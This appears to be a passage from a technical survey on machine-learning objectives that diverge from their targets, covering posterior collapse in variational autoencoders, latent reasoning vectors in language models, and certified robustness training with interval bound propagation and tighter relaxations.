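A small gap at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that the bound did no harm. Rainforth and colleagues estimated the gap of the 64-sample bound for each of their trained MNIST models:

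| Training objective | Estimated log-likelihood | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO | −86.21 | 0.47 |
| 64-sample bound | −84.52 | 1.59 |
| PIWAE, four groups of 16 | −84.40 | 1.27 |

The model with the smallest gap has the lowest likelihood. Rainforth and colleagues suggest that training on the ELBO may have made this model simpler, with a posterior that is easier for an encoder to match. This does not explain PIWAE's smaller gap, because PIWAE's estimated likelihood is at least as high as that of the model trained on the 64-sample bound. The lost likelihood is at most the gap at the best model minus the gap at the selected one, so a small gap at the selected model does not lower this limit.

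## Posterior collapse: autoencoders that ignore their latent variables

Training on the ELBO favors a decoder whose posterior is easy for the encoder to match. The easiest posterior to match is the prior, because the encoder can output it without using the data. When a VAE's decoder stops using the latent variable $z$, the posterior equals the prior. The encoder then outputs the prior for every input, and $z$ carries no information about $x$. This is called *posterior collapse*, and it can affect all latent dimensions or only some.

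### Text autoencoders that became language models

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) ran into this problem with a VAE for sentences. A recurrent language model predicts each word from the words before it and has no single representation of the whole sentence. They wanted a latent vector to hold global properties such as topic and style. Their encoder and decoder were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and the decoder received the latent vector as well as the previous words. In nearly every training run, the KL term fell to zero and the decoder became an ordinary language model.

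They attribute the collapse to the early stages of training, when a sampled latent vector is mostly noise to the decoder but the previous words are immediately useful. The decoder therefore learns to rely on the words. Almost no gradient then reaches the encoder, so training does little to make it encode anything.

They tried two countermeasures. *KL annealing* multiplies the KL term by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training, so that encoding information costs nothing at first. *Word dropout* replaces some of the previous words with a generic "unknown" token, which makes the decoder depend more on the latent vector. Without both techniques, the VAE reliably matched the plain language model and had a KL term of zero. With them, the test results on the Penn Treebank, a standard text corpus, were as follows (negative log-likelihood, lower is better):

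| Model | Decoder sees previous words | Decoder sees no previous words |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without a latent variable | 100 | 135 |
| VAE (upper bound on the cost) | 101, of which KL 2 | 125, of which KL 15 |

With the ordinary decoder, the latent vector cut the reconstruction loss to 99, but the KL term added 2, so the total was no lower than the plain language model's. The vector helped much only when the decoder had no other information.

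### Why collapse closes the gap

Setting the ELBO's two forms side by side shows what collapse does to each:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \;=\; \log p_\theta(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z \mid x)\big).$$

If the decoder ignores $z$, then $p_\theta(x \mid z) = p_\theta(x)$ for every $z$, and the reconstruction term equals $\log p_\theta(x)$ whatever the encoder outputs. By Bayes' rule, the true posterior equals the prior. An encoder that outputs the prior therefore makes both KL divergences zero, and the bound is tight.

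Whether collapse lowers the likelihood depends on the decoder. An *autoregressive* decoder predicts each word or pixel from the ones before it. Any distribution can be factorized this way, so a powerful enough autoregressive decoder can match the data without $z$. A decoder that generates pixels independently given $z$ can't represent any correlation between pixels without it. More generally, Melis, György and Blunsom (2020), in *Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives to Prevent Posterior Collapse*, prove that a collapsed model can match the data perfectly only if the data satisfy the independence assumptions that the model makes without $z$. They use this to explain why collapse is less common in image models that generate pixels or patches independently given $z$.

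In *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) argue that a powerful decoder should ignore $z$ even if optimization is perfect. They treat the VAE as a way to compress data, where a sender transmits $z$ first and then $x$ given $z$. An ideal code uses $-\log p$ nats for an event of probability $p$, so the full message takes $-\log p(z) - \log p_\theta(x \mid z)$ nats.

The sender can recover part of the cost. The choice of $z$ is a random draw from $q_\phi(z \mid x)$, and the sender can use a second message as the source of randomness. Once the receiver has decoded $x$, the receiver can run the same encoder and read the second message off the choice of $z$. This refund, which gives *bits-back coding* its name, is worth $-\log q_\phi(z \mid x)$. The expected net cost is

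$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q_\phi(z \mid x) - \log p(z) - \log p_\theta(x \mid z)\big] = -\text{ELBO} = -\log p_\theta(x) + \text{gap}.$$

The code is longer than necessary by exactly the gap, so using $z$ is worthwhile only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than the gap. Suppose a decoder without $z$ has a log-likelihood of −100 nats per sentence, and a model that uses $z$ reaches −99.5, but approximating its posterior with a Gaussian leaves a gap of 1 nat. Its ELBO is then −100.5, so training on the ELBO favours the collapsed model, even though the collapsed model has a lower likelihood. If the decoder alone already matches the data distribution, $z$ cannot raise the likelihood, and any gap makes the ELBO favour the collapsed model. Chen and colleagues conclude that a VAE models whatever it can in the decoder and puts only the remainder in $z$.

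### Equal ELBOs, different use of the latent variable

When the bound has no gap, the ELBO can be the same for a model that uses its latent variable and one that ignores it. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) splits the negative ELBO into a *distortion* $D$, which is the reconstruction error, and a *rate* $R$, which is the KL term. The mutual information between the data and the latent variable, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, lies between $H - D$ and $R$, where $H$ is the entropy of the data. Hence $D + R \ge H$. If the encoder, decoder and prior are all flexible enough, a model can reach any point on the line $D + R = H$. At one end, $R = 0$ and the decoder models the data without using the latent variable. At the other end, $D = 0$ and the latent variable contains all the information about the input. Every model on the line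 has the same ELBO and the same likelihood.

They built a small example with a known answer. A binary latent variable generates the data with added noise and shares 0.5 nats of information with them. A flexible model trained on the ELBO reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly, but with a rate of only 0.0002 nats. When they instead minimized the distortion while holding the rate near 0.5, the same model reached a rate of 0.4999, fitted the data equally well, and recovered the two original clusters. Dozens of random starts gave nearly the same results.

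On MNIST they trained one architecture, with a powerful autoregressive decoder, under different weights on the KL term:

| KL weight | Rate | Distortion | ELBO | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 | Unrelated to the input: an 8 comes back as a 3 |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 | Same digit and stroke width, details vary |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | −128 | Same digit in the same style |
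| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | −161 | Nearly pixel-perfect |

The top two models differ by only 0.3 nats in ELBO, but one ignores its latent variable and the other uses it to store the digit's identity. On Omniglot, 14 models had ELBOs within about 0.8 nats of the best one, while their rates ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats. Alemi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting rate and distortion separately.

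If the target is the likelihood, a collapsed model with a perfect decoder has lost nothing, so it is unclear whether collapse exploits the gap. The designer also wanted a useful representation, but neither the target nor the bound includes that goal. Real decoders are imperfect, so collapse may also lower the likelihood, and researchers disagree about whether the bound is the cause when it does.

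### An encoder that falls behind

In *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) attribute posterior collapse to the training dynamics. They trained a VAE on short sequences generated from a known model, using a single latent dimension so that they could compute the mean of the true posterior numerically. To compare it with the encoder's mean, they tracked both for 500 held-out sequences.

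At the start, the true posterior means and the encoder's means were near zero for every sequence. The true posterior means then spread out, which shows that the decoder had begun to use $z$, but the encoder's means stayed near zero. Finally, the true posterior means returned to zero, and the model collapsed.

The gradient of the ELBO explains this sequence. The likelihood term pushes the decoder to use $z$, while the gap term pushes the true posterior toward the encoder's output. If the encoder still outputs the prior, the gap term therefore pushes the decoder to stop using $z$. A perfect encoder would remove this pressure, because the gradient of the gap is zero wherever the gap is zero.

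He and colleagues therefore kept the same model and ELBO and changed only the training schedule. Before each decoder update, they updated the encoder until the ELBO stopped improving, which usually took 30 to 100 steps. After every epoch, they measured the mutual information between $x$ and $z$ under the encoder, and they returned to ordinary training once it stopped rising, usually within five epochs.

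The KL term would have been a poor signal for this purpose. Averaged over the data, it is the sum of the mutual information and the divergence between the encoder's average output and the prior. *λ-VAE* (2026) points out that minimizing the KL term does not distinguish between the two parts. In He and colleagues' annealed runs, the KL term rose early in training while the mutual information stayed small.

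They tested the method on two text datasets, Yahoo and Yelp, with five random starts each. "Cost" is the negative log-likelihood, which they computed exactly for the language model and estimated with 500 importance samples for the VAEs. "MI" is the mutual information in nats.

| Training | Yahoo cost | Yahoo MI | Yelp cost | Yelp MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a latent variable | 328.0 | – | 358.1 | – |
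| Ordinary VAE | 329.0 | 0.0 | 358.3 | 0.0 |
| VAE with KL annealing | 328.6 | 0.0 | 357.9 | 0.0 |
| VAE with KL weight 0.2 | 332.2 | 3.3 | 360.7 | 3.0 |
| Extra encoder updates | 328.2 | 3.0 | 356.9 | 2.4 |
| Extra encoder updates and KL annealing | 326.7 | 2.9 | 355.9 | 2.4 |

The extra updates prevented collapse and lowered the loss by 0.8 nats on Yahoo and 1.4 on Yelp. The same architecture could therefore reach a higher likelihood than it did with ordinary training, which is good evidence that ordinary training exploited the gap. The gain on Yahoo is less impressive because the VAE beat the plain language model there only when annealing was added.

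More encoder updates per decoder update also raised the mutual information, from 1.0 nats with 10 updates to 2.5 with 30 in single runs on Yelp. The full method took 2.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary training. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) accepts the same diagnosis but applies batch normalization to the encoder, rescaling its outputs across each batch of examples. This avoids the lag with almost no extra training time.

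### Collapse in the exact likelihood

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, studied a model in which collapse occurs without any gap. Its decoder is linear:

$$x = Wz + \mu + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

This is *probabilistic PCA*, a version of principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Its likelihood and posterior have closed forms. Each latent dimension corresponds to a column of $W$, and a dimension collapses when its column is zero.

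One direction is enough to show how this happens. Let the data have variance $\lambda$ along it, and let $w$ be the length of the column that models it. The model's variance in that direction is $w^2 + \sigma^2$, and the average log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12\left[\log(w^2+\sigma^2) + \frac{\lambda}{w^2+\sigma^2}\right].$$

This peaks where $w^2 + \sigma^2 = \lambda$. If $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, the best $w^2$ is 0.3. If $\sigma^2 = 1$, the noise variance alone exceeds the variance in the data, so the best $w$ is zero. The dimension then collapses even under the exact likelihood.

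If training also learns $\sigma^2$, these collapsed solutions are no longer local maxima in the linear model. Reducing the noise raises the likelihood, which makes the direction worth modeling. However, many public VAE implementations fix $\sigma^2$ at 1.

Lucas and colleagues then ask whether the ELBO makes matters worse. They consider a linear encoder that outputs a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance, and prove that the ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood. If the columns of $W$ are orthogonal, the true posterior also has a diagonal covariance, so the encoder can match it and the gap is zero. Otherwise, a small rotation of the latent space can bring the columns closer to orthogonal. This shrinks the gap but leaves the likelihood unchanged, because the likelihood depends on $W$ only through $WW^\top$. The rotation therefore raises the ELBO, so the starting point was not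 a local maximum. Training on the ELBO shrinks the gap along directions in which the likelihood is flat. A useful side effect is that each column is one of the principal components at the best solution.

The theorem does not extend to deep networks, since even a deep linear encoder can add new stationary points. To test how far the lesson about noise applies to nonlinear VAEs, Lucas and colleagues trained some with 200 latent dimensions on MNIST. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior was below 0.01 for at least 99% of inputs.

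| Initial $\sigma^2$ | Collapsed, $\sigma^2$ fixed | Collapsed, $\sigma^2$ learned | Final ELBO, $\sigma^2$ learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% | −1022.2 |
| 1 | 27% | 48% | −1011.1 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 29% | −1025.4 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23% | −1030.6 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 27% | −1038.7 |

More noise led to more collapse, as the linear analysis predicts. The model with the best ELBO still had nearly half its dimensions collapsed, so some collapse is compatible with a good fit. The runs that learned $\sigma^2$ from different starting points all ended with values between 1.18 and 1.32, but the share of collapsed dimensions ranged from 23% to 74%. The linear theory does not predict this dependence on the starting point. Lucas and colleagues suspect local optima are the cause, but they trained these networks on the ELBO, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the likelihood itself has such optima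 or whether they come from the gap between the likelihood and the ELBO.

### A likelihood that does not depend on the latent variable

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove that in any latent-variable model, the exact posterior equals the prior if and only if the latent variable is *non-identifiable*. They call a latent variable non-identifiable at a given parameter setting if $p_\theta(x \mid z)$ is the same for every value of $z$ on the observed data. This follows from Bayes' rule, because the posterior is proportional to the prior times $p_\theta(x \mid z)$, so it equals the prior exactly when that factor is constant in $z$.

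Their main example is a model that assigns each data point to one of two clusters and then passes it through a flexible function. They fit it to 5,000 points from two well-separated clusters. Different settings of the parameters reach the highest possible likelihood, so maximum likelihood does not favor one over another. One setting recovers the clusters. Another makes both of the model's clusters equal to the whole data distribution, and the flexible function alone produces the separation, so the cluster label makes no difference and its posterior collapses.

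To exclude the effects of variational approximation, they also ran a probabilistic PCA model with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples from the exact posterior. As they increased the noise, the likelihood became flatter in $z$ and the posterior moved toward the prior, and by a standard deviation of 1.5 it had collapsed. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) also finds collapse in a linear factor model with a tractable posterior, and suggests "latent variable collapse" as a better name.

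The theorem describes the collapsed state but not how training reaches it. It also applies only to the exact posterior. Wang, Blei and Cunningham acknowledge that an overly restrictive approximate posterior can collapse even when the exact one does not.

### How the explanations fit together

The three accounts are mostly compatible because non-identifiability describes the collapsed state, while encoder lag and excessive noise are two ways of reaching it. In He and colleagues' collapsed text models, the latent variable is non-identifiable because the decoder ignores $z$. In Lucas and colleagues' linear model, a zero column makes one latent dimension non-identifiable.

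Only the lagging encoder explains why the true posterior moved away from the prior and then returned, and why extra encoder updates helped without changing the model or the bound. It cannot explain collapse in probabilistic PCA with an exact posterior, or in Alemi and colleagues' small example, where the collapsed model was a global optimum of the ELBO.

The noise variance explains why weak decoders collapse and why some dimensions collapse before others. This explanation does not apply directly to text, because a decoder that outputs word probabilities has no $\sigma^2$. The linear theorem also can't explain the loss in likelihood from ordinary training on Yahoo and Yelp.

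Researchers disagree about how much the bound contributes to collapse. Wang, Blei and Cunningham conclude that collapse comes mainly from the model and the data. This is right when a collapsed solution has the highest likelihood, but He and colleagues found better solutions with the same model and data. That result and Burda and colleagues' experiment, which switched a trained model to the looser ELBO, show that the bound can cause collapse. However, removing the bound's gap would not rule collapse out.

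Melis and colleagues combine these causes with another, gradient noise. Sampling $z$ makes the decoder's gradient noisy, and a decoder that ignores $z$ removes that noise. A poor encoder makes the noise worse, which makes it harder to train a better encoder. Collapse ends this cycle by eliminating both the sampling noise and the gap.

### Remedies and what they change

Some remedies alter the objective, some the order of updates, and others the model.

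| Remedy | What it changes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| KL annealing | Objective, early in training only | Raises the weight on the KL term from near 0 to 1 |
| Reweighted KL term | Objective, throughout | Keeps the weight below 1 |
| Free bits | Objective, throughout | Removes the gradient of a dimension's KL term below a threshold |
| Extra encoder updates | Optimizer | Lets the encoder catch up before the decoder moves |
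| Constrained decoder | Model | Hides some of the context, so that $z$ has to supply it |
| Learned or smaller noise variance | Model | Stops noise from accounting for variation that $z$ could explain |
| Identifiable model | Model | Guarantees that different values of $z$ give different distributions over $x$ |

KL annealing ends by training on the true ELBO, so it can help only by steering training toward a better solution. It did not prevent collapse with the large LSTM decoders on Yahoo and Yelp, where the KL term still ended at zero. Lucas and colleagues found that the posterior typically collapsed again once the KL weight reached 1.

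A permanent weight below 1 on the KL term keeps the latent variable in use only if the weight is low enough. In He and colleagues' text models, weights of 0.2 and 0.4 did so, but 0.6 left the latent variable almost unused and 0.8 left the KL term at zero. With any weight below 1, the objective is also no longer a lower bound on the likelihood. With a weight of 0.2 on Yahoo, the KL term reached 19.1 nats, of which only 3.3 were mutual information. The other 16 or so came from a mismatch between the encoder's average output and the prior. The decoder had learned to decode latent vectors that the prior rarely produces, and the likelihood was worse than that of a collapsed model. Alemi and colleagues saw the same problem in images, where the model with a weight of 0.1 reconstructed digits almost perfectly but generated poor new ones.

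For a Gaussian decoder, Lucas and colleagues show that reducing the KL weight gives the same parameter updates as reducing $\sigma^2$, apart from a change in learning rate. Reducing $\sigma^2$ has the advantage of keeping the objective a bound, because the Gaussian's normalizing constant changes with $\sigma^2$ and penalizes a poor choice of noise level.

Free bits in effect subtracts at least a threshold amount from the objective for each latent dimension, even if that dimension's KL divergence is smaller. The objective still never exceeds the log-likelihood, but a collapsed dimension now leaves a gap as large as the threshold, so collapse no longer makes the bound tight. The encoder can raise each dimension's KL divergence up to the threshold without increasing the penalty. Lucas and colleagues cite reports that free bits makes training less stable. A related method, the delta-VAE, chooses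 the prior and the encoder's family of distributions so that they can never match exactly.

A designer can use the preference that Chen and colleagues identified to choose what the latent variable represents, by limiting what the decoder sees. They let an image decoder see only a small window of pixels around the one it was generating. The window was enough to model texture, but information about the overall shape had to pass through $z$. Their models, which also learned a more flexible prior to reduce the gap, set records for likelihood on MNIST and Omniglot at the time.

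Wang, Blei and Cunningham build the decoder of their identifiable VAE from functions that never map two inputs to the same output, and train the model on the standard ELBO. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the share of active latent dimensions rose from 0.1 to 1.0 and the test log-likelihood from −258.8 to −242.3. On Yahoo, the active share rose from 0 to 0.8, but the log-likelihood barely changed, from −519.7 to −519.5, and the model with extra encoder updates did slightly better at −518.6. Training also takes more computation because the decoder is the gradient of a neural network. Identifiability rules out only exact collapse, since a decoder whose output changes very slightly with $z$ is still identifiable, and its posterior can be almost identical to the prior.

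Melis and colleagues combine the multi-sample bound with a constraint on mutual information. The usual estimate of this information assumes that the encoder's output approximates the posterior, which the multi-sample bound doesn't require. They therefore reuse the bound's samples to estimate the true posterior's divergence from the prior. Their models avoided collapse and achieved a better balance between fitting the data and using the latent variable, although some trade-off remained.

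### Continuous reasoning states in language models

Language models usually reason by writing out intermediate steps. Several methods from 2025 replace those words with continuous vectors. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) analyses two of them, Coconut and CODI. In both, the model's internal state at one step becomes its input at the next for a set number of steps before the answer begins. Coconut gradually replaces written reasoning with these vectors during training, while CODI distils written reasoning into them. Posterior collapse in the strict sense can't occur, because the question completely determines the vectors and there is no prior or KL term. However, the answer may still not depend on the vectors, just as it may not depend on written reasoning.

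*ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a VAE that samples each reasoning state from a Gaussian that depends on the question and the earlier states. During training, it converts each segment of the written reasoning into an image. A fixed vision network followed by a small trainable network turns the image into the mean of the prior. The objective rewards correct answers and accurate prediction of the reasoning text, and its KL term pulls each state toward this prior.

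Here the reasoning state would still be informative if the KL term were zero, because it would match a prior that already contains information about the reasoning. Collapse would require the trainable network to give every image the same mean. The objective discourages this because the model must predict the words of each segment from the reasoning state alone, without the preceding words, which makes this part of the model a constrained decoder. The part that produces the answer is not constrained in this way, since it also receives the question.

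The objective also differs slightly from the bound that Wang, Liu and colleagues derive it from. In the derivation, the prior for predicting a word depends only on the earlier words of the segment, but in training it depends on the whole segment, including the word to be predicted. They make this change for stability and speed, but it means the objective is no longer a lower bound on the probability of the reasoning text.

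With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, ReGuLaR solved 34.9% of problems on GSM8K-Aug, a set of school math problems, compared with 26.6% for the best earlier latent method, CoLaR, and 20.5% for Coconut. On the harder MATH benchmark, it averaged 11.9% across four models with all the reasoning compressed into a single state, compared with 7.8% for CoLaR, which used about 62 states. Accuracy is indirect evidence that the answers use the states. Swapping in states from a different question would test this more directly.

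*Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) avoids the lagging encoder by fitting a separate Gaussian to each training sequence in 16 quick updates, and reports that this prevents the collapse common in language VAEs. Its decoder also has a short context window, which by Chen and colleagues' argument should itself encourage use of the latent variable, so the fitting procedure may not be the only reason the model avoids collapse.

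Faster fitting or a better encoder would not help when a model that ignores its latent variable can reach the same likelihood as one that uses it. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) splits a language model into a router, which selects a latent variable, and a generator, which writes the response. Both are expressive language models, so they can divide the work in many ways and still produce the same distribution over responses. In one of these solutions, the generator ignores the router. A pretrained model starts close to that solution because it already predicts text well without a latent variable.

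## Training neural networks to be provably robust

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel it after changes to the pixels that are too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs *adversarial examples*. To rule them out, designers choose a radius $\epsilon$ and ask that the classifier give the right label for every version of the input in which each pixel differs from the original by at most $\epsilon$. The target, which training should minimize, is the *worst-case loss*:

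$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-loss and the maximum is over all allowed inputs $x'$. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, a common radius is 2/255, or two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

Most of these networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit whose input can change sign within the allowed region splits the problem into two cases, so the number of cases can double with each one. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) notes that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard.

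*Adversarial training* searches for a damaging input by gradient ascent and trains on whatever it finds. Since there may be worse inputs, this minimizes a lower bound on the target and doesn't guarantee robustness. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a seven-layer network this way on CIFAR-10. It classified 88.7% of test images correctly, and 72.4% withstood a strong attack. A *verifier*, a program that tries to prove that no allowed change to an image alters its label, then ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and certified none of them.

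*Certified training* minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead, which is the direction that carries a guarantee.

### Interval bound propagation

The most common way to get an upper bound is *interval bound propagation* (IBP). It replaces every number in the network with an interval that contains all the values the number could take. Mao, Balauca and Vechev give the example of a network that computes $y = 2 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, with both inputs in $[-1, 1]$:

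1. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies in $[-2, 2]$.
2. The ReLU turns this into $[0, 2]$.
3. Subtracting from 2 gives $[0, 2]$ again.

This proves that $y$ is never negative. In general, a linear layer with weights $W$ and offset $b$ turns intervals with centers $c$ and radii $r$ into intervals with centers $Wc + b$ and radii $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute value of each weight. A ReLU applies to each end of an interval separately.

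At the last layer, IBP computes an upper bound on how far each wrong class's score could exceed the correct class's score. If all these bounds are negative, the network is provably robust at that input. The log-loss rises with each difference in scores, so computing it from the upper bounds gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This bound takes little compute and is differentiable, so gradient descent can minimize it.

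The intervals in the example are exact, but intervals are usually wider than the true range. If $x$ is in $[-1, 1]$, then $x - x$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives $[-2, 2]$ because it treats the two copies of $x$ as unrelated. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that these errors grow as they pass through the layers. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) describes a small network in which the wrong class always trails by at least 0.3. The interval bound allows that class to lead by 0.6, so IBP can't certify the network even though it is robust.

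Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, compare the true and computed radii for two linear layers when every input has radius $\epsilon$:

$$r_{\text{exact}} = |W_2 W_1|\,\epsilon, \qquad r_{\text{IBP}} = |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\epsilon.$$

Positive and negative terms can cancel in the first expression but not in the second. *Tightness* is the ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius, so a tightness of 1 means the interval is exact. In a randomly initialized linear network, tightness falls with the square root of the width and exponentially with depth. With two layers and 500 hidden units, it is only 0.056.

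### Networks that are easy to analyze

Training on the IBP loss therefore starts from a very loose bound, which it can reduce by making the network easier to analyze. Suppose two hidden units both equal $x$, with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, and the output weights them by 3 and −1. The output is $2x$, which lies in $[-2, 2]$, but IBP gives $[-4, 4]$. Changing the weights to 1 and 1 makes the interval exact without changing the function.

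Most networks can't remove cancellation so easily. Mao, Müller and colleagues prove that the interval for two linear layers is exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. For a network with $d$ inputs, $d$ outputs and no zero weights, this condition allows only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ signs in the combined weight matrix to be chosen freely. With $d = 100$, that is 199 out of 10,000. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites one proof that networks certifiable by interval analysis are universal approximators and another that interval certification has fundamental limits. The first result doesn't mean that training will find an accurate network of practical size.

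Mao, Müller and colleagues measured tightness on CIFAR-10 for very small perturbations of each input. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust.

| Training | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | – |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
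| Adversarial | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

IBP training made the intervals nearly exact, but ordinary accuracy was 18 to 27 points lower than with adversarial training. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), an early paper on the method, had already reported that the bounds tightened during training until they came close to those of a much more exact solver.

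IBP training also changes the activations. Müller and colleagues call a ReLU unit unstable if the interval for its input contains zero. On average, 65.5% of units were unstable in an adversarially trained network and 1.2% in an IBP-trained one. Part of this difference comes from the loose intervals in the adversarially trained network. The CTBENCH experiments avoided that problem by sampling perturbed inputs and counting the units that actually switched between active and inactive. On MNIST, the IBP-trained network still had only about a third as many switching units as one trained with a strong form of adversarial training.

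IBP-trained networks also have fewer active units. An inactive unit outputs zero, so it passes on neither uncertainty nor information. Some later methods leave even more units inactive on MNIST but are more accurate, so inactive units alone don't explain IBP's lost accuracy.

It is harder to tell whether training has sacrificed the target, because nobody can compute the worst-case loss of the adversarially trained network. In CTBENCH, at radius 2/255, the IBP-trained network withstood attack on 56.1% of images and the verifier certified 56.0%, so its true robustness is known almost exactly. The adversarially trained network withstood attack on 72.4%, although stronger attacks might lower that figure. IBP training therefore probably reduced real robustness at this radius in exchange for provability. At 8/255, the two networks withstood attack on 35.5% and 35.9% of images, but ordinary accuracy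 was 48.5% with IBP and 78.7% without.

A certificate is valid even if training changed the weights to make the proof easier. If the intervals show that the correct class always scores highest, no allowed perturbation can change the label. A network that is easy to analyze is useful in itself, because a robust network without a proof doesn't provide the same assurance. By contrast, a simpler posterior gives a VAE's designer nothing they asked for, even though the ELBO is also always a valid bound. The drawback of certified training is a visible drop in ordinary test accuracy. The certificate also doesn't cover changes outside the chosen region, such as a rotation of the image.

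### Tighter bounds that train worse

If loose intervals force networks to be too simple, a tighter bound should help. A *relaxation* encloses a network's possible values in a simpler shape, and IBP's boxes are the crudest kind. Tighter relaxations bound each unit by linear functions of earlier units and trace these bounds back to the input, so they correctly evaluate $x - x$ to zero.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five relaxations on four image datasets, using the same relaxation to train each network and to certify it. They scored tightness on an ordinarily trained network, by the area under the curve of certified examples against radius. The results for a convolutional network on MNIST, with a radius of 0.3, were:

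| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified after training | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | Yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | No |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | No |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | No |

On CIFAR-10, interval bound propagation (IBP) certified 29.0% of inputs, while the best of the tighter relaxations certified 24.3%. A tighter relaxation outperformed IBP only once, by 0.7 points, with a fully connected network on FashionMNIST.

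This is a paradox because a strictly tighter relaxation certifies every example that a looser one does on the same network. Jovanović and colleagues prove that the best network under the tighter relaxation must therefore score at least as high. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP but still did worse, so gradient descent must be failing to find the better networks. The tighter multi-sample bound for autoencoders had a similar problem because it gave the encoder a noisier gradient.

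Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss, one of which is discontinuity. When a unit's input can have either sign, CROWN bounds its output from below by either zero or the input itself, depending on which end of the input's interval is farther from zero. Take $\text{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$ with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. For any $w$ between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. CROWN's lower bound is also 1 when $w$ is zero or slightly negative, but it drops to $w$ as soon as $w$ is positive. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump.

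The other property is *sensitivity*, or how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move along a line, the IBP bound is piecewise linear. DeepZ and CROWN divide by the width of each unit's interval, which produces ratios of polynomials. Each additional pair of layers can multiply the degree of these polynomials by three times the layer width, and the resulting functions can have many poor local optima.

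The table fits this explanation, but the relaxations differ in other ways too. A more direct test used loosened versions of IBP. One version widened the intervals by a fixed amount before each ReLU layer. Others widened them by at most that amount, which made them strictly tighter, but the widening jumped discontinuously as the weights changed. With a maximum widening of 2 on MNIST, the continuous version certified 73.4%, and a tighter version with few jumps certified 78.3%. When the jumps were a thousand times as frequent, the loss became impossible to optimize and the result fell to 11.3%, about what a network gets by always answering with the same digit.

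### Smoothing the loss

If the shape of the loss is the problem, smoothing it should let tighter relaxations win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replaced the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over small random changes to them. The average is continuous even where the original loss jumps. They estimated its gradient by evaluating the loss at randomly perturbed weights, and certified every network with the same precise verifier. The certified accuracies of a three-layer network were:

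| Dataset and radius | IBP | CROWN | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

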